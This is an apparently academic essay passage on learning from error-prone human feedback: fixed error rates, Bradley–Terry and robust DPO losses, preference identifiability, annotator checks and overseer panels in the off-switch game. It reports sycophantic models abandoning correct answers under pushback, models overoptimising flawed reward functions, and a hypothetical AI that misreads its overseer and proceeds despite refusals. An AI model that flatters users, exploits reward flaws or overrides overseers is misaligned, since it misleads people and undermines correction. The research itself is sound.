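The AIs in all these models calculate expected utility, but language models may defer for different reasons. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that training on human feedback teaches them that people reward agreement. A language model then treats a request to reconsider as evidence that its first answer was wrong, and it may give way to a person who is mistaken. This explanation is tentative because the study could not examine the models' internal workings. In off-switch game terms, such a model behaves as if p were high whenever someone objects. It would be easy to stop, but also easy to talk out of a correct answer.

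*The Pushback Paradox* (2026) introduces a benchmark for how far a single user instruction can move a model away from the action it would have preferred. The benchmark was run on twelve models from six providers to find which of them accept correction without being exploitable. Compliance alone does not show whether a model considers how reliable the person is. An experimenter could test this by telling a model how often its overseer had been right, and varying this record separately from the stakes. For the action worth +10 or −50, a model that followed the theory would obey a "stop" from someone who was right 70% of the time and ignore one from someone who was right 60% of the time. Many developers would probably prefer a model that stopped in both cases.

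## Learning what an overseer wants from answers with a fixed error rate

Developers often train a language model on human feedback by showing people two of its replies and asking them to pick the better one. From many such choices, a learning program fits a reward function, a formula that gives every reply a score, and the developers then train the model to produce replies with high scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method for simulated robots and video games. On eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match the results of training on the true reward. The contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and usually answered within three to five seconds. People make mistakes at that speed, so the program needs an assumption about how often the answers are wrong.

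### The likelihood of an answer

Suppose Rob summarises hotel reviews for Alice and wants to know whether she prefers short or detailed summaries. He shows her one of each and asks which is better. If Alice is p-rational and prefers short summaries, she picks the short one with probability p.

The same reasoning applies to any hypothesis that predicts which of two options she prefers. Suppose she gives n answers, her errors are independent, and k of her answers disagree with the hypothesis. The probability of her answers if the hypothesis is true, which statisticians call its likelihood, is

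p^(n−k) × (1 − p)^k.

Her answer changes Rob's odds only when his two hypotheses predict different answers. Both predict that she prefers accurate summaries to inaccurate ones, for example, so asking about accuracy leaves the odds unchanged. When the predictions differ, each answer multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis it supports by p/(1 − p), which is 9 at p = 0.9 and 1.5 at p = 0.6.

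If Alice picks the short summary four times and the detailed one once, her answer for "detailed" cancels one of the four for "short". The remaining three multiply the odds that she prefers the short summary by 9³ = 729 if p is 0.9, but only by 1.5³, or about 3.4, if p is 0.6.

### Counting disagreements

The likelihood depends on the hypothesis only through k, the number of disagreements. Each extra disagreement divides the likelihood by p/(1 − p), which is greater than 1 when p is above one half. In that case, the best-fitting hypothesis is the one with the fewest disagreements, and Rob can find it without knowing the exact value of p.

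A wrong p distorts Rob's confidence. If Rob starts with even odds and assumes that p is 0.9, the five answers make him 99.9% sure that Alice prefers short summaries. If p is really 0.6, the same answers justify only 77% confidence. In the off-switch game, an AI this overconfident might act without asking.

The value of p also matters when Rob has prior beliefs. Suppose Rob starts out believing, at odds of 100 to 1, that Alice prefers detailed summaries. Answers for "short" must outnumber those for "detailed" by three to reverse that belief if Rob assumes p = 0.9, and by twelve if he assumes p = 0.6.

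The true p determines how often the best-fitting hypothesis is correct. For a 99% chance that most of Alice's answers are right, Rob needs 5 answers if p = 0.9, 13 if p = 0.8 and about 130 if p = 0.6.

In *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) built a program that uses ten comparisons to work out which task a user wants a simulated robot to do. The robot has already practised many tasks, such as running in various directions. The program draws a pool of candidate tasks and selects the one that the fewest answers contradict.

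Ren and colleagues compare this problem to the Rényi–Ulam game, a guessing game with yes-or-no questions in which some answers may be false. Their program assumes that at most two of the ten answers are wrong and counts the patterns of errors still possible for each candidate. Each candidate starts with 56 patterns: one with no errors, 10 with one error and 45 with two. If the first answer agrees with a candidate, 46 patterns remain for it. If the answer contradicts the candidate, one of the two permitted errors has occurred and only 10 patterns remain. The program asks the question whose two possible answers would divide the total count across candidates most evenly, so that either answer rules out about half of the patterns.

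They compared this with a simpler strategy that ignores a candidate as soon as one answer contradicts it. The two did equally well when every answer was correct. When each answer had a 20% chance of being wrong, both did worse, but the simpler strategy's performance fell much more. At that rate, ten answers contain more than two errors in about a third of runs, so the program's assumption was often wrong. In a further test, a human participant compared the robot's paths according to an assigned goal and got 6.2% of the answers wrong. The program did better with these answers than with the simulated ones.

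### How much one answer can count

A fixed p also limits the influence of any single answer. With p = 0.9, one answer can change the odds by at most a factor of 9, no matter how much better one option seemed than the other.

Reward learning usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which puts no limit on the penalty for a surprising answer. The model is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with the noise level β set to 1 because the program can adjust the scale of the scores instead. When a person picks a reply that scores d points lower than the other, the log probability of that choice is −ln(1 + exp(d)). This is close to −d when d is large, so the penalty keeps growing with d.

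Alice's five answers show the effect if each hypothesis predicts how much she prefers one summary to the other. The "short" hypothesis predicts that she prefers the short summary by 1 in the four comparisons where she chose it, and by 12 in the fifth, where she chose the detailed one. The "detailed" hypothesis predicts that she prefers the detailed summary by 1 in all five. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the five answers favour "detailed" by about 2,200 to 1, although four of them contradict it. With a fixed p of 0.9, they favour "short" by 729 to 1.

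If Alice follows the Boltzmann rule, the first result is right. She would make a mistake at a difference of 12 only about once in 160,000 comparisons, so the fifth answer would be strong evidence against the "short" hypothesis. But if she sometimes clicks the wrong button, one misclick could outweigh all her other answers to Rob.

Christiano and colleagues combined the two models by adding a 10% chance of a random answer to the Bradley–Terry model. The probability of preferring a clip that scores d points higher is then

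0.9 / (1 + exp(−d)) + 0.05.

However surprising an answer is, its probability is at least 0.05, so its logarithm is at least ln 0.05, or about −3. One answer can change the odds by a factor of at most 19. In Alice's case, the mixed model gives odds of 2.4 to 1 in favour of "short", which seems reasonable given four ordinary answers and one very surprising one.

Christiano and colleagues made this adjustment for the same reason psychologists include a lapse rate, which is that people sometimes err even when the difference is extreme. They wrote that their adjustments had helped in early experiments. But none of the six variations they later tested removed the random answers, so those tests do not show how much this assumption contributed. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that they did not explain why they chose 10%. That paper also tests versions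 of its own models with a constant share of random answers, but estimates the share from the data.

### Simulated annotators

Researchers also use fixed error rates to simulate human annotators. Testing a learning method on human answers is slow, and a person's true reward function isn't available to check the result against. A simulated annotator solves both problems, because the researcher chooses the reward function and can generate any number of answers from it. Christiano and colleagues used a simulated annotator that never erred. In most of the video games, training on human answers worked about as well as training on the same number of simulated answers, or slightly worse. It often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer simulated answers. The researchers listed human error as one possible cause of the gap, along with inconsistency between contractors and an uneven rate of work.

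Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) argued in *B-Pref* that perfect answers make a test unrealistic. Their benchmark has several simulated teachers, each with a different weakness. The "mistake" teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Others follow the Boltzmann rule, pay most attention to the end of a clip, skip comparisons in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour, or call similar clips equal. Lee and colleagues tested two leading learning methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods learned fairly efficiently when the answers were correct, but often did poorly with the mistake and Boltzmann teachers. *RIME* (2024) proposes a learning method for unreliable answers and also uses the mistake teacher.

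For language models, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, simulated a pool of 13 annotators by giving commercial language models different instructions and examples. During training they reversed 25% of the answers at random, to imitate the inconsistency of individual people. They left out these reversals when they compared finished models, because uniform errors do not change the ranking. A short calculation shows why. If a model's replies are better than a reference model's in a share w of comparisons, annotators with flip rate ε will prefer them in a share

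(1 − ε)w + ε(1 − w) = ε + (1 − 2ε)w.

The observed win rate rises with the true win rate w as long as the flip rate ε is below one half. At a flip rate of 25%, a model that should win 60% of its comparisons wins 55%, and one that should win 40% wins 45%. The order stays the same, but the gap halves, so researchers need roughly four times as many comparisons to measure it equally well.

The errors mattered more during training. A reward function learned from human answers is imperfect, and a model trained too hard to maximise it starts to exploit its flaws, which researchers call overoptimisation. When Dubois and colleagues trained models on human answers, quality rose and then fell during training. Their varied, error-prone annotators reproduced this pattern, but a single, more consistent GPT-4 annotator did not. Testing methods on GPT-4's answers alone would have wrongly suggested that training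 could continue for much longer. Overoptimisation was strongest when the researchers used both the random reversals and the 13 annotators, though it also seemed to occur with the reversals alone.

The 25% error rate still only roughly imitated people. Dubois and colleagues measured variability by how often one annotator's answer differed from the majority of three others. The figure was 0.35 for humans, 0.43 for the simulated pool with reversals and 0.26 for the pool without them. Training on the more realistic annotators also produced a worse model. In human evaluations, the model trained on the error-prone pool won 43% of its comparisons with a fixed reference model, compared with 50% for one trained on the GPT-4 annotator and 44% for the model before either kind of training.

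*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) likewise used data with 25% label noise and found that combining several reward models reduced the problem. The benefit remained at 35% noise.

Like any fixed p, a uniform flip rate unrealistically assumes that the annotator errs as often between a terrible reply and an excellent one as between two similar ones. Some researchers therefore make the chance of error depend on the scores, as Lee and colleagues did for their Boltzmann teacher. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows how such errors could arise. Suppose every annotator judges each reply with a personal bias and always prefers the reply that then seems better. An annotator picks the worse reply only if the difference between the two biases outweighs the real difference in quality. If those differences in bias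 follow a logistic distribution across annotators, the population's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and if they follow a normal distribution, the choices follow the normal-noise rule.

On this account, each annotator answers consistently, so one who gets a pair wrong will make the same mistake on seeing it again. The errors look random because the researcher does not know which annotator will answer.

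### Correcting the training for wrong answers

A learning program can allow for wrong answers if it knows what share of them to expect. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studies how to do this in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without first fitting a reward function. The paper assumes that people's true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that a random process then reverses each answer with probability ε. This flip rate therefore excludes cases in which a person, choosing according to the Bradley–Terry model, picks the worse reply before any reversal.

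DPO trains the model by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the answers. For each comparison, let m be the margin by which the model favours the reply that the person chose. The margin measures how far training has raised the odds of that reply relative to the other one. The ordinary loss, also called cross-entropy, is

ℓ(m) = ln(1 + exp(−m)).

It is large when the model favours the rejected reply and approaches zero as the model favours the chosen reply more strongly.

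One correction is to put the reversals into the likelihood. The loss becomes

−ln[(1 − ε) / (1 + exp(−m)) + ε / (1 + exp(m))].

With ε = 0.05, this is exactly the mixed model of Christiano and colleagues.

Label smoothing instead replaces each answer by a weighted mixture of itself and its opposite:

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m).

Chowdhury and colleagues attribute this version of DPO to Mitchell, who called it conservative DPO in 2023. Their own method, robust DPO, subtracts the opposite answer and rescales the result:

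[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

The reason for subtracting becomes clear from the average over possible reversals. Suppose the model favours the truly preferred reply by m. With probability 1 − ε the program sees the correct answer, and with probability ε it sees the opposite one. In the average, the terms containing ℓ(−m) cancel, and ℓ(m) has the coefficient

[(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε) = 1.

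The expected loss is therefore the ordinary loss on correct answers. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased.

Because ℓ(−m) equals ℓ(m) + m, label smoothing simplifies to ℓ(m) + εm, and the robust loss to ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε). The ε terms have opposite signs, so the two corrections have opposite effects. Wrong answers already make the model less decisive than it should be. Label smoothing makes it even less decisive, while robust DPO compensates by widening the margin between the two replies.

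The table shows what a model would learn with a flip rate of 10% if it had unlimited data and could fit every comparison separately.

| Training loss | Learned preference when 95% of people truly prefer a reply | Learned preference when 60% do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 86% | 58% |
| Label smoothing | 78.8% | 56.4% |
| Likelihood with reversals | 95% | 60% |
| Robust DPO | 95% | 60% |

Chowdhury and colleagues correctly object that the likelihood with reversals, like label smoothing, is a biased estimate of the ordinary loss on correct answers. But the table shows that this bias need not lead to wrong preferences. If the assumed flip rate is right, maximising this likelihood also recovers the true preferences from enough data.

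All four methods score the same reply higher. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank replies correctly, because a developer can then generate several and pick the best. For that purpose, a uniform flip rate may do little harm even uncorrected. Other uses depend on the size of the scores. Christiano and colleagues add up rewards over time, so a learner that underestimates large differences may accept one serious failure in exchange for several small gains. Ordinary training on human feedback also weighs the reward against a penalty for departing too far from the original model, so halving all the scores has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

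Robust DPO works only if the flip rate is below one half and the program is given its value. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose this value by cross-validation, which means testing different values on data held back from training. An overestimate can be harmful. Suppose the true rate is 10% but the program is set to 20%. When 95% of people prefer one reply, ordinary DPO would learn a preference of 86%. The robust loss corrects this to (0.86 − 0.2)/0.6, or 110%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so training keeps increasing the margin between the two replies.

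The same thing can happen even with the right flip rate if the model is flexible enough to memorise individual answers. The robust loss for a single answer has no lower limit, so the program can always reduce it by increasing the margin m. Only contradictory answers to similar comparisons keep m from growing.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a guarantee under stricter conditions. It applies to a simplified type of language model, and the original model must produce sufficiently varied replies. With n comparisons, the error in the learned parameters is then at most proportional to

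(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(number of parameters / n).

To keep this limit the same, the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². Compared with a flip rate of zero, this is about 1.6 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 10%, 4 times as many at 25% and 25 times as many at 40%. For an overseer who answers at random part of the time, 1 − 2ε equals q, the share of answers she chooses deliberately.

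Experiments on label smoothing have given mixed results. In tests on film reviews and on Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, Chowdhury and colleagues found that ordinary DPO got worse at high flip rates and that robust DPO handled the errors better than label smoothing. Lee and colleagues had found that label smoothing did not help with the wrong answers in their benchmark, but according to Chowdhury and colleagues, another group reported in 2024 that it improved reward models trained on noisy data. Label smoothing discourages extreme margins, so it may help a program that would otherwise memorise wrong answers, even though it does not remove their average effect.

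### Ignoring very surprising answers

An unbiased loss does not limit the influence of a single wrong answer. When the model strongly favours the rejected reply, robust DPO pushes it towards the chosen one slightly harder than ordinary DPO does. With the likelihood with reversals, the push instead fades as an answer becomes more surprising.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes another loss with this property, called Soft-TAC. For each comparison, it measures agreement on a scale from −1 to 1 with a smooth S-shaped function of the difference in reward. As the curve becomes steeper, the measure approaches +1 for every agreement and −1 for every disagreement, so minimising the loss becomes the same as minimising the number of disagreements. The program can do this without being given p.

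Muslimani and colleagues prove that in this limit, wrong answers do not change which reward function is best if the chance of error is below one half in every comparison. That chance can vary between comparisons, as long as some reward function available to the program matches all of the person's true preferences. If the chance of error is a fixed ε, this last condition is unnecessary. A reward function that disagrees with a share w of the person's true preferences is expected to disagree with a share ε + (1 − 2ε)w of the answers, which increases with w, so the ranking of reward functions stays the same.

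They then tested Soft-TAC against the ordinary loss on human judgments. In a simulated moon landing, using 148 comparisons by one person, programs trained with Soft-TAC landed on the pad in 70% of attempts, and those trained with the ordinary loss did so in 50%. The results varied so much between runs that this difference could easily be due to chance. Soft-TAC did better on a task with a robot arm, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The two losses performed about equally on a hopping task.

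The difference was clearer in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. To teach a program to drive fast, the researchers used 1,429 comparisons between recorded drives to adjust only one part of the reward function, the weight on progress along the track. The ordinary loss set this weight to 0.5, while Soft-TAC set it to 7. Programs trained with Soft-TAC averaged 270.7 seconds on their fastest laps, compared with 277.7 seconds for the others. In tests on all 552 cars in the game, they left an average of 1.2 laps unfinished, compared with 11 for the others.

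Muslimani and colleagues explain that under the ordinary loss, the minority of comparisons that the reward function misranked cancelled the influence of those it ranked correctly. The misrankings probably arose because a reward function with one adjustable weight could not fit every comparison. Human error is a less likely cause, because the researchers had labelled each pair by lap time. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of limiting the influence of surprising answers, but it does not measure how well Soft-TAC performs as people make more mistakes.

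Limiting that influence also means that a program will learn little from an overseer's answer that is surprising only because the reward function lacks a feature. For example, Rob took Alice's order for tea to be a slip because the model left out her colds. The Bradley–Terry model could give her order much more weight, but it would do the same if she had merely misspoken.

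## Measuring p and combining several overseers

Rob can count Alice's disagreements without knowing her exact p, but he must assume that p is above one half, and her choices cannot confirm that assumption. Suppose Alice orders coffee on 80% of mornings and tea on the rest. She might prefer coffee and have p = 0.8, or prefer tea and have p = 0.2. Any sequence of orders is equally likely under both hypotheses, so more observations would not help Rob choose between them.

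A person with utility function u and accuracy p makes the same choices between two options, with the same probabilities, as a person with utility function −u and accuracy 1 − p. This means u and p are not identifiable from such choices alone, even with unlimited data. An AI that settled on the wrong pair would treat every refusal as a reason to go ahead.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) extend the problem to every kind of irrationality. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, a rule for turning any reward function into behaviour. All her biases and mistakes belong to the planner. A planner and a reward function fit the person if together they produce her behaviour. They assume that the AI already knows what she would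 do in every situation, so the problem can't be solved by collecting more data on her behaviour.

Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question.

Such a planner looks contrived, and scientists normally avoid contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Their second theorem, which they state informally, is that some absurd explanations are simpler than the reasonable one, and that an explanation with the opposite reward function is about as simple as the reasonable one.

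To prove the second part, take a planner P and a reward function R that fit the person. Define −P as the planner that treats any reward function the way P would treat the negative of that function. Applying −P to −R then gives the same behaviour as applying P to R, because the two minus signs cancel. Reversing two signs adds only a few characters to a program, so the two explanations have nearly the same length. Swapping p for 1 − p and u for −u is a simple case of this construction.

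For the first part, note that any explanation that fits the person is enough to compute her behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd ones come close to that minimum:

- she wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless;
- she is perfectly rational, and what she wants is to do exactly what she does;
- she is perfectly anti-rational, and what she wants is to avoid doing what she does.

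A reasonable explanation has to contain much more. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of people's real preferences would have to specify the size of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last step with examples and call it a conjecture. The theorem also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the reasonable explanation is a single character. They exclude this by requiring a language in which operations such as reversing a sign can be written briefly.

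Evidence about how a person thinks might help where behaviour does not. In one of their examples, a poker player calls with a very strong hand. She may want to win the money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and be judging from his confidence that he holds the only hand that beats hers. She calls in both cases, but her reasoning differs. To use evidence about her reasoning, an AI would have to know what each step refers to, which is itself a hard problem.

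### Assumptions that break the tie

People judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. For a p-rational overseer choosing between two options, assuming that p exceeds one half is enough to infer both the overseer's preference and p. If Alice orders coffee on 80% of mornings, this assumption implies that she prefers coffee and that p is 0.8.

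However, the assumption has to hold for each kind of case. Alice refuses rooms on the thirteenth floor out of superstition. If Rob assumes that she is usually right about these rooms, Rob will conclude that she dislikes them, and further refusals will only strengthen that conclusion.

Stronger assumptions can separate what a person wants from some of her mistakes. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider someone who compares short stretches of a robot's path to a treasure. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the map on the left will reappear on the right, so she prefers a path that heads left. A learner that assumed she knew the map might conclude that she values the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each path by the rewards along it plus the value she expects afterward. Her mistake about the map then goes into the second term, and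 the learner can still recover the correct reward function. Their proof assumes that she prefers one path to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after it. This excludes someone who reliably picks the future she likes less, as does assuming that p is above one half.

Knowing what kind of mistake a person makes is not always enough to infer her preferences from her behaviour. Many people are more impatient about a delay that starts today than about an equal delay next year, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that such a person's behaviour generally reveals too little about her preferences to identify the policy that best satisfies them.

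### Questions with known answers

If someone else already knows the right answers, p is easy to estimate. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) notes that the estimate is the share of questions the overseer gets right. With 100 questions and a true p of 0.9, the estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

This is too imprecise for some of the decisions in the off-switch game. Even an overseer with p = 0.97 has about a 5% chance of answering all 100 questions correctly. When Rob was 90% sure that Alice wanted the hotel, the threshold for p was 0.988. To be 95% confident that her p exceeded it, Rob would need to see about 245 correct answers with no mistakes.

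Companies that buy human judgments often hide questions with known answers, called golden questions, among the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) says that a good golden question has a nearly certain answer and looks like the other questions. If careful people would split evenly between two answers, a wrong answer does not show carelessness. If the question stands out, people can answer it carefully and rush the rest. Anthropic's dangerous command met both conditions, since it was plainly harmful and appeared as a normal permission request.

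To find golden questions for comparisons of AI replies, Liu, Cai and colleagues used a reward model, a program that predicts human preferences. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model predicted more than 90% of the human choices in the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. They then tested such questions on 90 annotators, alongside explicit instructions such as "Please select the first option". For each type of check, they measured how much more accurately annotators who passed answered the remaining questions than those who failed. The difference was larger for the golden questions, so these were better for identifying careful people.

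Golden questions must have answers that are known for certain, so they are easy by design. An overseer may do much worse on the close or complicated cases for which a company most needs her judgment. An estimate of p from golden questions applies to those cases only if p is the same for easy and hard questions.

### Agreement between overseers

Two overseers can also provide information about p without anyone knowing the right answers. Suppose each is right with probability p and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

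a = p² + (1 − p)², which rearranges to 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)².

If the two overseers agree on 82% of cases, (2p − 1)² is 0.64. Then 2p − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, and p is either 0.9 or 0.1. Both values fit because two overseers who are nearly always wrong agree just as often as two who are nearly always right. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual assumptions that exclude the lower value. Researchers assume that nobody's p is below one half, that the average p is at least one half, or that one particular person's p is at least one half.

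If two overseers may have different values of p, we can learn only the product of their reliabilities from how often they agree, where each person's reliability is θ = 2p − 1. An agreement rate of 82% could come from two overseers who both have p = 0.9, or from one who never errs and one with p = 0.82.

A third overseer makes the problem solvable. Suppose the first and second agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives the three products:

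θ₁θ₂ = 0.48, θ₁θ₃ = 0.32 and θ₂θ₃ = 0.24.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives θ₁² = 0.64, so θ₁ = 0.8. The same steps give θ₂ = 0.6 and θ₃ = 0.4, so the three overseers have p = 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) uses this calculation to estimate the accuracy of paid workers. Its guarantee requires more questions for the same precision when workers are less reliable. If everyone's θ falls from 0.8 to 0.4, it requires sixteen times as many.

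The calculation belongs to the one-coin form of a model that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, when researchers were studying how to combine several doctors' diagnoses. In this form, each person has a single accuracy that "remains stable over time and across different tasks" (*Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourced Classification*, 2019). Bonald and Combes also assume that both answers are equally likely to be correct.

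These assumptions can fail badly for reviewers who approve nearly everything. Suppose two reviewers each approve 97% of requests at random without reading them. They agree 94.2% of the time, and the formula gives p = 0.97. If half the requests were harmful, each reviewer would be right only half the time. The full Dawid–Skene model avoids this mistake by letting accuracy depend on the right answer, as the separate success rates p⁺ and p⁻ do for good and bad actions, but it is harder to estimate. The method in *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) needs statistics on only two reviewers at a time for the one-coin form, but on three at a time for the full model.

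Shared errors make the formula overestimate p, even if each overseer's accuracy is constant. Suppose two overseers are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of cases and the formula correctly gives p = 0.8. If they err on the same fifth of cases, they always agree and the formula gives p = 1. In an intermediate case, a single draw determines whether both are right or both are wrong in half of the cases, and their errors are independent in the rest. They then agree on 84% of cases, and the formula gives p of about 0.91.

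Two people who make the same mistake also agree, but the formula allows only for coincidences between independent errors and counts all other agreement as accuracy. Adding overseers who share the same errors does not expose the problem, but testing overseers on questions with known answers can.

### Annotators who are careful or toss a coin

Many comparisons of AI replies have no known right answer. People legitimately prefer different replies, so an annotator who disagrees with a colleague may still be doing the job well. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore models whether annotators are careful. An annotator considers a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise picks one of the two replies at random. A careful annotator prefers each reply with the same probability as the population does. η plays the same role as q in the rational-or-random variant,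 except that careful annotators can disagree.

The usual way to check annotators is to have an expert judge a sample of the same comparisons. This works poorly when opinion is closely divided. If the population splits 60 to 40 on a comparison, a careful annotator will agree with a careful expert 52% of the time, and an annotator who tosses coins will agree 50% of the time. If the population splits 95 to 5, the figures are 90.5% and 50%.

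On three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, most comparisons were close. Even the best possible test would have needed 100 to 500 checked answers to tell a careful annotator from a less careful one with reasonable confidence. If each annotator produces 1,000 answers a week, an expert would have to redo a large share of them. The company might do better to hire the expert as an annotator, but it would still need a way to check the expert.

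Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing annotators some of the comparisons twice. If a careful person gives two different answers with probability δ/2, the rate of agreement between the two answers is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

This does not depend on how the population splits. In their calculations, the method usually needed fewer checks than the expert did, especially when most comparisons were close.

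The value of η inferred from an agreement rate depends on how attention lapses. Suppose careful people never change their minds, so δ is 0, and an annotator agrees with herself 82% of the time. The formula gives η = 0.64, which is right if she neglects the same comparisons both times, perhaps because the replies are long. If her attention lapses independently at each viewing, her answers agree more often than chance only when she is careful both times. The agreement rate is then 1/2 + η²/2, which gives η = 0.8.

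Repeating a comparison also won't reveal an error that the annotator makes every time. An annotator who always clicks on the left-hand reply will agree with herself perfectly unless the company swaps the order of the replies.

One reason to measure annotators' care is to pay them for it. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that annotators weigh pay against effort and dislike risk, and that the company sees only how many of n checks they pass. They compare a fixed bonus for passing enough checks with pay that rises in proportion to the share passed. Both schemes leave the company worse off than if it could observe η directly. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with the bonus and 1/n with proportional pay, so quadrupling the number of checks cuts it to a little under half with the bonus and to a quarter with proportional pay. The bonus does worse because annotators who are comfortably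 above the pass mark can be less careful until they run a real risk of failing. Under these assumptions, no other scheme can improve on the 1/n rate, although another might have a smaller shortfall for a given n.

### Majority votes

A company that cannot find a more accurate overseer can ask several and follow the majority. If three independent overseers each have p = 0.8, all three are right with probability 0.512 and exactly two are right with probability 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five overseers, it is right 94.2% of the time. If p is below one half, the majority is less accurate than a single overseer. With p = 0.4, the majority of three overseers is right only 35.2% of the time.

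The gain depends on whether the overseers make different mistakes. In every row of the table, each overseer is right 80% of the time.

| How the errors arise | One overseer | Majority of three | Majority of five | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 100% |
| In half of the cases, all are right or wrong together | 80% | 84.8% | 87.1% | 90% |
| Each is right 95% of the time on four-fifths of cases and 20% on the rest | 80% | 81.5% | 81.1% | 80% |
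| All err on the same fifth of cases | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the third row, the overseers judge each case independently, but most of them get the difficult fifth of cases wrong. A larger panel is more likely to decide the easy cases correctly and the difficult ones incorrectly, and overall five overseers do slightly worse than three.

In the off-switch game, a panel can replace the single overseer, with p as the accuracy of its majority vote. For the action worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −1000 with probability 0.1, the threshold for p was 0.917. One overseer with p = 0.8 falls short, as does a majority of three such overseers, but a majority of five exceeds the threshold if their errors are independent. If the overseers are all right or all wrong together in half of the cases, no panel is large enough, because the majority's accuracy never exceeds 0.9.

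Another option is to require unanimous approval. Three independent overseers all approve a good action with probability 0.512 and a bad one with probability 0.008. Waiting for their decision is worth 0.512 × 9 − 0.008 × 100 = 3.8, compared with −2.3 under a simple majority. Requiring unanimity blocks nearly half of the good actions, but this is worthwhile when a bad action would do a hundred times as much harm as a good one would do good. If the overseers' errors are shared in half of the cases, all three approve a bad action 10.4% of the time, and the value of waiting falls to −4.5.

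If the overseers differ in accuracy, the best rule is a weighted vote. Bonald and Combes prove that when accuracies are known and errors are independent, each vote should have weight ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the factor by which one answer changes the odds. An overseer with p = 0.9 has a weight of 2.20 and one with p = 0.7 has a weight of 0.85, so two overseers with p = 0.7 cannot outvote one with p = 0.9. A simple majority of these three would be right 86.8% of the time, so the company would do better to follow its best overseer alone.

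### How often human evaluators disagree

In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao et al., 2024), three experts evaluated software that AI systems had written for 55 tasks. The experts decided separately whether each system had met each of 365 requirements, which took them about 58 hours in total. Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the decisions. If two equally accurate people made independent errors, 10% disagreement would imply p = 0.95 and 30% would imply p = 0.82. But some disagreements arose because a requirement was ambiguous, and in those cases neither expert had necessarily made a mistake.

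The experts spent another 28.5 hours debating their decisions until they reached a consensus. Zhuge and colleagues then treated each departure from this consensus as an error. The table compares the majority vote's error rate with the rate expected from the experts' individual error rates if the three had erred independently.

| System under evaluation | Individual error rates | Majority error if independent | Actual majority error |
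|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 7.4%, 7.9%, 16.7% | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-Pilot | 9.0%, 12.6%, 23.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| OpenHands | 10.1%, 10.9%, 21.9% | 5.2% | 5.7% |

The vote did better than the best individual in all three cases. It did slightly worse than it would have if the experts' errors were independent, which suggests that they shared some errors. The number of shared errors may be larger than this suggests, because the same three people produced the consensus. If all three made the same mistake at first, they had nothing to debate and probably kept the mistake. Zhuge and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may have survived the discussion.

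Judgments about which of two AI replies is better seem to be noisier. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues, researchers have found noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. In the AlpacaFarm study, a human annotator's answer differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time. If all four annotators had the same accuracy and erred independently, this would imply p = 0.73, or a flip rate of 27%, close to the 25% used in the study's simulation.

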